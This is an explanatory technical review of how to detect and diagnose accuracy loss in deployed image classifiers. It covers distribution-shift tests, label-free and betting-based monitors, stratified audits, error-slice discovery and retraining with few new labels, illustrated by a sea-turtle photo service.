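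Sun and Lampert also tried a chi-squared test on the predicted labels, but it gave far too many false alarms. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many labels appeared only once or not at all in a batch. By the usual rule, a chi-squared test needs at least five expected images per class, so a label that makes up 1% of the total requires a batch of at least 500 images.

### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal accuracy

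An operator can't calculate accuracy from unlabeled images alone, because the same images are compatible with different true labels. If the classifier labels 100 murky pictures "fish", it could be right about all of them or none. Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the images relate to their labels. The label-shift correction assumes that recall has not changed. Another common assumption is that the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right. If its confidence averages 0.80 on the 160 underwater turtles, the estimate would be 128 right answers, even though only 32 are right.

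Assuming covariate shift is also not enough by itself, because it only lets the operator apply what they learned from the labelled images to similar ones. The labelled test set at launch contained only 20 underwater turtles, too few to measure recall precisely, and perhaps none from a silty harbour.

A shift can also be real but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The difference did no noticeable harm to the classifier. In another of their experiments, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the change, but accuracy barely changed. For a photo service, a holiday weekend with many more beach pictures could also trigger an alarm with little effect on accuracy.

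They suggest labelling the images that the second classifier most confidently classifies as new, and measuring accuracy on those. In their experiments, this gave a good idea of whether the shift was harmful and required labels for only one in a hundred to one in a thousand images. Several later methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful.

### D3M: disagreement between versions of a model

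D3M (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*) needs no labels once the model is in use. It replaces the network's last layer with one that gives a range of plausible scores for each image, then samples from this range to produce many alternative sets of predictions. On batches of normal images, D3M records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high.

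If the deployed model has begun to make more mistakes, a model that had learned the correct rule would disagree with it more often than before, provided the right label for each image has not changed. It is less certain that more disagreement means more mistakes, because good models might disagree more with the deployed model on a batch where it happens to be right.

The link from disagreement to errors rests on the experiments, because the proof offered by Nguyen and colleagues has a condition that can never hold. The proof, which covers two classes, is that accuracy falls when disagreement rises by at least twice an upper limit on the size of the shift. The size of the shift is defined as the largest change in the share of images with any given property. "These two models disagree on it" is itself a property of an image, so disagreement cannot rise by more than the size of the shift.

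The method's false-alarm guarantee applies to an idealised version that can search every model with low error on the training distribution. If none of these models disagrees more on the new images than on normal ones, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen limit by at most a small amount, which shrinks quickly as the training set grows. The guarantee does not cover harmless shifts that increase disagreement. The method can also miss harmful shifts. If the low-error models already disagree at least as much on normal images as on the new ones, it detects harmful shifts hardly more often than it gives false alarms.

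The experiments allowed a 10% false-alarm rate and used three cases where accuracy was known to fall: new photographs similar to CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart-disease records. The table gives detection rates. Detectron is an earlier method that keeps the training data and trains further models during monitoring.

| Data | New examples | Black-box shift detection | Detectron | D3M |
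|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |

D3M did nearly as well as Detectron on the images, without needing the training data. On the heart-disease records, its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 examples. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on hospital records from 2018 onwards, and it gave few false alarms even though the patients changed over time, while the model's performance hardly changed.

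In the three cases in the table, every new example came from the changed source. A random batch of 50 photographs from the diving clubs' service would contain one turtle on average, so the table's detection rates probably do not apply to such a batch.

### WATCH: betting against an unchanged world

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose main alarm relies on labelled examples, which arrive one at a time. The monitor scores each example by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label, then ranks that score among earlier ones. It converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1, with low values for unusually bad predictions. If nothing has changed, all values are equally likely.

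An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on which p-values will come next. When the gambler bets on low values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If there has been no real change, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would take it past 100.

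WATCH also runs a second bet that uses only the images, without labels. If this bet indicates a covariate shift, WATCH gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new images. The main alarm sounds only if this reweighting does not account for the new results. An alarm with no sign of change in the images suggests that the labelling rule has changed.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that these weights are correct and the labelling rule is unchanged, so an alarm may also mean that the weights are wrong. It also requires that each new example depend at most on which examples came before it, not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later version, after an AI-assisted review exposed an error in the original theorem. The condition holds for the kind of shift that WATCH monitors.

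One test of WATCH brightened part of a stream of CIFAR-10 images. With the mildest brightening and more than half the images untouched, the standard betting method raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH also raised no alarm with medium brightening and 40% of the images untouched, but it raised one with the strongest brightening and 30% untouched. These results are averages of only five runs.

The speed measurements come from tabular data, with 200 runs per dataset. After the labelling rule changed in medical-spending data, WATCH needed an average of 116 examples to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. The averages were 190 and 603 for bicycle rentals, and 173 and 803 for superconductors. Both methods had the same 1% limit on false alarms.

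WATCH's definition of a mild shift may not suit a photo service. Recall on underwater turtles was 20% both at launch and after the clubs joined. If WATCH gives enough weight to the underwater turtles in the launch test, the new errors will match those expected from that test and should not trigger an alarm. WATCH adapts by changing how many possible labels it gives for an image, so that the right one is usually among them. A service that displays a single label would still get most underwater turtles wrong.

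### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

The most recent of these methods combines a few true labels with many unlabelled images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply provisional labels. In its simplest form, the estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat{R} = D_{\text{unlabelled}} + E_{\text{labelled}} - D_{\text{labelled}}$$

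- $D_{\text{unlabelled}}$ is how often the deployed model disagrees with the provisional labels on the unlabelled images.
- $E_{\text{labelled}}$ is its true error rate on the labelled images.
- $D_{\text{labelled}}$ is how often it disagrees with the provisional labels on those same labelled images.

Suppose the two models disagree on 12% of the unlabelled images and 10% of the labelled ones, where the true error rate is 20%. The estimated error rate is then 12 + 20 − 10 = 22%. This estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled images measure that model's bias. A better second model makes the estimate less variable.

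The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. The limit on false alarms covers the whole period of monitoring and requires no assumption about the kind of shift. But the labelled images must be a random sample of what arrives, so the guarantee doesn't hold if users label only the pictures they complain about.

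Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the limit on false alarms was 25%, which is loose for a working service. The true average error crossed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When the deployed model supplied its own provisional labels, their method again raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labelled images alone.

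The unlabelled images therefore saved 30 to 40 labels out of roughly 800. Averaging the error rate over the whole period also delays the alarm after a long stretch of good results. If the error rate jumps by 10 points after 1,000 normal steps, the average takes another 1,000 steps to rise by 5 points.

### Watching single classes

None of these three methods monitors individual classes. D3M measures disagreement over a whole batch, WATCH runs one main bet on all examples, and prediction-powered risk monitoring tracks one average error. In the diving clubs' service, overall error rose from 3.0% to 4.1%. With a tolerance of 2 points, prediction-powered risk monitoring should not raise an alarm, because the rise is only 1.1 points and the method does not count the loss of one rare class as harm. An operator could apply it to turtles alone, but only 2% of randomly chosen images would show one,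 so labelling one image per step would yield about one turtle every 50 steps.

Running a separate test for every class increases the number of false alarms. With 100 classes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, an operator should expect five false alarms per round. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Repeating the tests also adds false alarms. Testing three classes every week makes 156 tests a year, with about eight false alarms expected.

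The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by giving each of the 100 classes a limit of 0.05%. KS(conf) then needs about 2.2 times as many images per class to detect a gap of the same size. A betting monitor can make the same correction by raising the stake required for an alarm from 100 to 10,000. In the earlier example, the alarm would then require 28 p-values of 0.1 in a row instead of 14.

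Without labels, the operator can group photographs only by predicted class. Most of the missed turtles are in the "fish" group, where their share has risen from about 0.7% at launch to 4.2%, a change of 3.5 points. Over all photographs, the change is at most 1.4 points, and KS(conf) would need a batch of about 13,500 to bring its threshold down to that level at a 1% false-alarm rate. Within the "fish" group, it would need about 2,600 for a threshold of 3.5 points, even with the 1% divided among three predicted classes. The recent 10,000 photographs include 2,912 predicted as "fish", which is just enough if the missed turtles' confidence scores differ clearly from those of the fish.

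## Finding the failing class and condition with labelled samples

An alarm or a complaint shows that something may be wrong, but developers need to know which class fails, in which condition and how often, for example that recall for turtles underwater is 0.60. They cannot estimate recall from complaints alone, because users report mistakes far more often than correct labels. Recall among the reported turtles would be close to zero however well the classifier worked.

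### Labelling a stratified sample

The most direct method is a stratified audit. The developers sort recent photographs into groups by predicted label and image condition, which a program can estimate from the pixels. They then check a random sample from each group by hand. Suppose the service with a label for rays recently received 2,650 underwater photographs, and the developers check 100 from each of three groups:

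| Classifier's label | Photographs | Checked by hand | Turtles among those checked | Estimated turtles in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle | 250 | 100 | 96 | 240 |
| Ray | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Anything else | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 240 out of 400, or 0.60. In general, for class $y$ in one condition,

$$\hat{R}_y = \frac{N_y\,p_y}{\sum_k N_k\,p_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of photographs with predicted label $k$, and $p_k$ is the share of the checked ones that really show class $y$. Without this scaling, the table would give 96 out of 136, or 0.71. That is too high because the developers checked 40% of the "turtle" group but only 25% of the "ray" group.

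A sample of only the photographs that the classifier labelled "sea turtle" would miss all 160 turtles it labelled "ray", so the audit has to include photographs with other predicted labels.

The sample of 100 in the last row of the table contained no turtles, but this would happen about 5% of the time even if 3% of those 2,000 photographs showed turtles. In that case, the classifier would have missed 60 more turtles, and recall would be 0.52. The developers could split this group by the classifier's score for "sea turtle" and check more of the photographs with higher scores.

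Even so, stratifying saves work. It took 300 checks to find 136 turtles, and finding as many with a simple random sample of the underwater photographs would have taken about 900.

### How many photographs a cell needs

A cell is one class in one condition. With a simple random sample of $n$ photographs from the cell, the 95% interval for a recall of $r$ is roughly

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

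At a recall of 0.60, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 0.18 with 30 photographs, 0.10 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. Only photographs that actually show an underwater turtle count towards these totals.

With thirty photographs, the developers could estimate that recall is between 0.42 and 0.78, clearly below the 0.95 at the surface. They would need more to check a remedy that raises recall from 0.60 to 0.70. With separate samples of 100 before and after the remedy, the standard error of the difference is 0.067, so they could easily miss that gain. With 400 in each sample, the standard error is 0.034.

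Divers often take several pictures of the same turtle, and these add less information than pictures of different animals. If 100 photographs come from 20 bursts of five, and the results within a burst have a correlation of 0.5, the sample provides only as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent photographs.

### Testing many cells

Testing every cell separately produces false findings, just as separate alarms for every class do. With 20 classes and three conditions there are 60 cells, so testing each at the 5% level would give about three false findings even if no cell had a real problem.

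The cell with the lowest measured recall will look worse than it is. If all 60 cells have a true recall of 0.90 and the developers check 30 photographs in each, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 0.77. A second sample from that cell would probably give a figure nearer 0.90.

The Bonferroni correction would set the p-value limit for each cell at 0.083%, and an interval of the same width would then need 2.9 times as many photographs. Under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the developers rank the p-values from lowest to highest and compare the $k$-th with $k$ × 0.05/60, so the fourth must be at most 0.33%. They report every cell up to the last one that passes. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the reported cells to 5%. The developers could also use the first audit only to choose the worst five cells, then test those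 on a fresh sample with a Bonferroni limit of 1%.

The number of cells grows quickly as developers add attributes. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used a language model that can read images to tag photographs of five kinds of bear. The tags described the animal, its background and the whole image, including properties such as lighting. A program then searched combinations of three attributes for error slices, defined as groups of at least ten images with accuracy at least 20 points below the overall figure. It found 1,086 slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and text.

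Some of these slices could have low accuracy by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 78% everywhere, a slice of ten images has about a 5% chance of falling below 58%. The slices also overlap, because one misclassified photo of a bear can belong to many combinations, so there are fewer separate problems than the 1,086 slices suggest.

### How automatic slice discovery works

A table of cells covers only the conditions that the developers thought of. Slice discovery methods search for other groups of images with many errors. They still need true labels, and they use images from outside the training set because, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, point out, a deep network often fits its training images almost perfectly. Most methods follow three steps:

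1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. Some methods use the classifier's own features and others use CLIP.
2. An algorithm groups images that look alike and have similar errors.
3. A person or another model describes each group in words.

The method that researchers most often use for comparison is Domino, from 2022. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, adapted it to chest X-rays. It chooses slices to maximise

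$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is a slice, $u_i$ is an image's embedding, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ is its predicted label. A larger $\gamma$ gives the labels more weight relative to appearance. Hazy photographs of turtles misclassified as "ray" would tend to end up in one slice, because they look alike and share both labels.

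Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours, then picks a group of limited size whose members have large errors and many links to one another. They tested it on dcbench, a collection of classifiers with known weak slices. The usual score is Precision@10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known weak slice.

| Cause of the weak slice | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
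|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 47% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| Rare in training | 61% | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Wrong training labels | 61% | 52% | 43% | 29% |

Even the best method therefore filled four or five of the ten places with other images.

### Searching listed dimensions or searching freely

Developers can also list the dimensions in advance, tag every image and search the combinations, rather than searching freely. They then know what each slice means. However, automatic tags contain mistakes, which blur the difference between groups.

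Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, correct for this by checking 60 images per attribute by hand. Suppose a program tags turtle photographs as murky or clear. The "murky" tags are right 70% of the time and the "clear" tags 90%. If the classifier's error rate is 31% on photographs tagged murky and 13% on those tagged clear, its error rate in truly murky water is

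$$\frac{0.31\times 0.9 - 0.13\times 0.3}{0.7+0.9-1} = 0.40$$

The correction assumes that, for a given water clarity, the classifier makes errors equally often whether or not the tag is right. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold.

The method was tested on a network tasked with recognising a person in 202,599 celebrity portraits. The network was 94.4% accurate but often labelled people in hats as "artifact". For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% with CLIP's tags and 61% after correction, compared with 69% using the dataset's own labels. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% against a true rate of 51%. The method's top seven slices included all six of the truly worst ones.

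They also ran three free-search methods on the same portraits. Overlap here is the number of images that two slices share, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the five worst true slices | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 | 24% |

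Domino put nearly two thirds of all errors into one slice, which gives a developer little idea of what to fix. The comparison favours searching along the listed dimensions, though, because the same dimensions defined the "true" slices. A search not restricted to the list might find a real weakness that the list omits.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for object detectors. Language models describe possible weaknesses in full sentences, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Another model scores how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps the descriptions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. In a test with 21 expert-defined weaknesses, 74% of the method's 102 descriptions matched a real weakness, and together they covered 90% of the list. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and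 covered 71% of the list.

Those figures are probably too favourable to GH-ESD, because the language model that judged the matches had also proposed many of the descriptions. The researchers had also removed every error outside the defined weaknesses from the test data, whereas a real audit contains many isolated mistakes. Proposals based only on general knowledge of what makes a picture difficult gave a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for proposals based on the dataset and 0.73 for both together.

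### Whether a slice holds up on new images

The error rate of a discovered slice can be badly misleading, because the algorithm searches for errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would make its accuracy on these photographs appear to be zero.

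*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for object detectors by adding correct detections that lie close to the errors in the embedding. It also lets experts type in a suspected weakness and test it. Such a search still depends on how well the embedding matches the description.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from slices. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images and described where the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below the average for that kind of object.

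Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct, including 73% of those for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. Descriptions were no more reliable when the slice looked consistent. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 displayed images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. All three people who saw the same slice gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases.

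Scores on standard datasets also vary with the set-up. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues list a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured 0.53 with an ordinary network. One likely reason is that the validation images in *CB-SLICE* had the same imbalance as the training set, so few birds appeared against mismatched backgrounds. These birds made up only 5% of the whole slices that best matched the known weaknesses. A developer who looked at ten typical images would have judged those slices much too favourably.

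The turtle service's developers should therefore follow up a discovered slice with another stratified sample. If the slice suggests "turtles in green water", they should check a random sample of green-water photographs, including those the classifier labelled correctly.

### Whether the description names the cause

A description of a classifier's errors can be accurate on new images and still name something that only accompanies the cause. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the frontal X-rays that showed a finding. The word that best distinguished the resulting errors was "portable", because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays. The errors came from the wrong labels, which replacing the machines would not have corrected.

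Konforti and colleagues tried to find causes more directly with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named attributes, such as a bird's size, and chooses the label from those alone. Changing one attribute by hand shows how much it affects the label. On Waterbirds, the model labelled about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain its errors. In one slice, it had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. In another experiment, on portraits, Domino's description attributed errors on women to the word "man".

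This method explains the errors of the bottleneck model, which may differ from those of the classifier already in use. It also requires a list of attributes that includes the real cause. Developers investigating the turtle errors could use a simpler method and alter the colour or haze of surface photographs, as in the controlled experiments. "Underwater" is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the classifier still labels 60% of underwater turtles correctly.

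### Errors that depend on class and light together

Low recall for turtles in dark water could mean that darkness affects turtles more than other animals, that all animals are harder to recognise there, or that turtles are hard to recognise everywhere. To separate these possibilities, the developers need to measure recall for turtles and for other animals in both well-lit and dark water. Suppose recall falls from 0.95 in well-lit water to 0.60 in dark water for turtles, and from 0.96 to 0.94 for rays. Turtles then lose 33 percentage points more than rays, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 points if there are 100 photographs of each animal in each condition.

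Slice discovery methods generally do not make this comparison. HiBug2 discards a combination if its accuracy is higher than that of a broader group containing it, but it can keep one that is slightly worse by chance.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' classifier for enlarged hearts, whose errors depended on both the diagnosis and the camera angle. Only 2% of its training images of enlarged hearts were side views. Slicing with embeddings of the images gave a precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.91 using embeddings of the recorded metadata, which included the angle. Without slicing, 30% of the errors came from the weak group. A photo service could similarly use the exposure time and sensitivity that many cameras store in the file.

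Metadata did not help with every kind of failure. When wrong training labels caused the failure, metadata alone scored 0.36, and more than half the runs produced no valid slice. Each test set had 300 images, about 60 of them from the weak group. Results improved when that group's share rose from 20% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also used NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, including dim light and water. GH-ESD scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27. These scores are averages over all the contexts, so they do not measure how well either method finds a class that fails only in dim light.

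Weaknesses can also change when developers replace the classifier. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices for different models and found an average overlap of 86% among four object detectors but 31% among the three bear classifiers. They suggest that detectors struggle with the same inherently difficult scenes, while classifiers' errors depend more on their training data. A new classifier therefore needs its own audit, even if the photographs have not changed.

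## What happened when new labelled images were added

The obvious remedy for a classifier that misses underwater turtles is to label more photographs of them and retrain it. In the dark-room experiments, training on photographs from the room raised accuracy there by six points. Some field trials produced large gains from a few labels, but in others the retrained model did worse than the original.

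### Ten to twenty labels at a new marine site

Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi set out to measure how many labelled images a monitoring programme needs at a new site. Their 928 runs used five collections of marine photographs:

- DeepFish, which separates photographs with fish from empty ones at 20 Australian reef sites;
- AQUA20, with 20 categories of marine life from mixed, mostly tropical sources;
- Brackish, with six kinds of animal in a murky, greenish Danish fjord;
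- Moorea, with nine kinds of coral and other seabed cover in French Polynesia;
- Coralscapes, with 14 kinds of seabed cover in the Red Sea.

In 240 of the runs, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi trained on 19 DeepFish sites and tested on the remaining one, with no labels from it. A linear probe on DINOv2 had an average F1 of 0.70. F1 ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across sites, excluding one that had no empty photographs to test, so some sites needed no new labels and others needed many. They attributed most of this variation to unequal class sizes, not to how the sites looked.

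In another 40 runs, they applied the DeepFish models to the other four collections without further training. They averaged the features of each new class's labelled images and gave every test image the label of the nearest average. The best F1 was 0.84 on AQUA20, 0.44 in the Danish fjord, 0.18 on Moorea and about 0.04 on Coralscapes.

The other 648 runs measured the effect of labels directly by training on DeepFish together with up to 100 labelled images per class from AQUA20, Moorea or Brackish. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the three collections.

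| Labels per class | DINOv2, linear probe | Standard deviation | ResNet-50, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi conclude that 10 to 20 labelled images per species are enough for reliable recognition at a new site. That holds for AQUA20, where DINOv2 reached 0.90 with 10 labels per class. But the average over three collections was 0.73, so the other two must have averaged about 0.65. In the fjord, DINOv2 reached only 0.83 with 100 labels per class. The average error also fell from 27% with 10 labels to 16% with 50, so accuracy had not levelled off at 10 or 20.

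The averages for larger numbers of labels may also be too favourable. When training used all of a class's images, none remained for testing, and the class dropped out of the average. This happened to three of Moorea's nine classes at 20 labels and to six of AQUA20's classes at 50 labels. The fjord data had enough images of every class, but the images are video frames, and 100 frames may show far fewer than 100 animals.

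ResNet-50 did nearly as well as DINOv2 once it had 10 labels per class, so most of the improvement came from the labels rather than the newer model. Also adjusting DINOv2's internal layers did not help. With 10 labels per class, that version scored 0.66, while the linear probe scored 0.73.

These figures are less informative about a single failing class, because six classes can average 0.79 when five have a recall of 0.91 and the other has a recall of 0.19. The trials also taught the models new classes, whereas the turtle service already has a turtle class that works on beaches. That earlier training might reduce the number of labels the service needs, or might increase it if the model learned to associate water with another animal. Twenty underwater turtles are a reasonable first batch for training, but the developers would need a separate, larger sample to check whether recall had improved.

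### How the gain differs between classes

In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) measured in more detail how classification performance on AQUA20 changes with the number of labels. They left DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. For each number of labels, they drew 100 random training sets and tested each resulting classifier on the same 1,612 images. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores.

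| Images per class (at most) | Training images in total | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 100 | 76.1% |
| 13 | 260 | 81.8% |
| 144 | 1,779 | 88.5% |
| All | 6,559 | 91.5% |

Increasing the number of images per class from one to 13 added 27 points, and increasing it from 13 to 144 added fewer than 7. With 144 images per class, the result was close to the 88.9% that an earlier team had published after fine-tuning the ConvNeXt network on the full training set.

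The results for single classes came from runs that used 80% of the training set:

| Class | Images in the full training set | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 300 | 0.978 |
| Octopus | 20 | 0.944 |
| Ray | 382 | 0.929 |
| Fish | 2,200 | 0.928 |
| Coral | 1,562 | 0.908 |
| Shark | 71 | 0.843 |
| Fish in groups | 272 | 0.835 |
| Flatworm | 50 | 0.819 |

Across the 20 classes, a class's F1 had almost no correlation with its number of training images (0.06). Similarity to other classes seems to have mattered more. The classifier labelled 8.9% of the groups of fish as single fish and 16.2% of the flatworms as sea slugs, which some flatworms mimic. The evidence on rare classes is limited because the test set contains only 13 flatworms and 10 octopuses. Still, the class with the fewest images may not be the one that most needs new ones.

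The turtle result is encouraging for the diving clubs' service. Turtles were among the easiest classes to recognise once the training images were also underwater, which suggests that water does not usually hide their distinguishing features. But the test was easier than real use, because the AQUA20 images are already cropped to the animal and the training and test images come from the same collection. The training set contains duplicates or near-duplicates of 17.1% of the turtle test images. However, removing every test image with such a match lowered macro F1 by at most 0.06 points. Even if turtles alone had caused that drop, their F1 would have fallen by only about 1.2 points.

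### More labels or a better base model

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested how much extra labels help when the new photographs come from other places. He fine-tuned DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, on 42,719 cropped images of 28 British classes. The test used 20,212 photographs from a separate citizen-science archive. Training on a random 10% of the crops, about 150 per class on average, gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. The extra crops came from the same archive as the first 10%, so they may have added little variety. (The average also hides the rare classes, which had fewer than 150.)

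Older networks seem to have needed more labels. Fergus describes an earlier study of Canadian camera-trap photographs in which classes with fewer than 500 training images averaged 0.75 recall, with large differences between classes, while classes with more than 1,000 averaged 0.97. The best model's accuracy still fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

Fergus also repeated the fine-tuning with a newer version of DeepFaune, built on DINOv3, without adding any images. Accuracy at naming the exact species rose from 88.8% to 90.6%, and the number of roe deer labelled as fallow deer fell by 69%. The newer base model therefore corrected most of a confusion that a developer might otherwise have tried to fix by collecting thousands of deer photographs. This is a single case, and the two versions did not differ significantly in a stricter test on 1,850 photographs from other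 contributors, which used a coarser level of naming. Still, a developer can quickly try a newer base model on existing labelled images before collecting more.

### Retraining on past images and testing on later ones

The trials so far trained a model once. Regular retraining is harder because the model learns from last month's labelled photographs but has to classify next month's. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, built StreamTrap to test this, using 546 automatic wildlife cameras, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months.

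The study divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days. After each period, a model was fine-tuned on all the labelled images so far and tested on images from the next period. The initial model was BioCLIP 2, a foundation model trained on images and names of living things, which can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of species names. Without fine-tuning, BioCLIP 2 had a balanced accuracy above 90% at 161 cameras, but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

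The main comparison used 20 cameras, chosen to range from easy to hard for BioCLIP 2:

| Training | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.8% |
| Naive retraining on past images | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on past images | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe on images from every period | 90.4% |

At all 20 cameras, naive retraining (ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network) did worse than no retraining, by 0.4 to 54.6 points. The last row is an upper limit, since a deployed system cannot train on future images.

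### Why naive retraining failed

Jeon and colleagues identify class imbalance as one of two main causes. A camera photographs whatever walks past, and the two most common species made up about 71% of a typical camera's images. They had about 4,500 images between them, compared with about 49 for the two rarest. Ordinary training aims to reduce average error, which depends mostly on the common species. Balanced accuracy gives every species equal weight, so it shows the errors on rare species more clearly. Overall accuracy on the same cameras might have fallen much less.

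The other cause is change over time. To measure changes in the mix of species, Jeon and colleagues added up the absolute changes in each species' share from one period to the next, then averaged over all the periods. If a camera's images go from 70% deer and 30% boar to half of each, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Their two example cameras scored 0.12 and 0.77. Vegetation, weather and light also changed, but this measure does not capture those changes.

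To separate the causes, the researchers naively trained a model on labelled images from every period, so that the training data covered the same months as the test. This model still did worse than unmodified BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time cannot be the only problem.

### The improved recipe

The recipe combines two existing methods. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original network fixed and trains small additional matrices in some of its layers. This limits how much of its earlier knowledge the network can lose. The other method, Balanced Softmax, changes the quantity that training minimises to

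$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{\eta_c}}$$

where $\eta_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of training images in that class, and $y$ is the correct class.

Balanced Softmax uses the counts $n_c$ during training but not in deployment. Suppose the training set has 900 fish and 100 turtles, and a hazy picture is equally typical of both. Ordinary training teaches the network to favour fish by 9 to 1 for that picture. With Balanced Softmax, the counts supply that factor of 9, so the network can learn equal scores for the two animals. The deployed service then leaves out the counts and gives fish and turtle even odds.

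Balanced Softmax and LoRA improved the score substantially only when used together. In a comparison on 20 cameras, using training images from every period, full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss function scored 85.9%. Balanced Softmax alone scored 85.1%, LoRA alone scored 86.0%, and the two together scored 90.3%.

When the recipe had only past images to learn from, it did worse than no retraining at five of the 20 cameras in the main comparison. Retraining helped mostly where the original model, BioCLIP 2, was weak. The ten cameras where it was already strongest gained 0.1 points on average, while the other ten gained 12.6.

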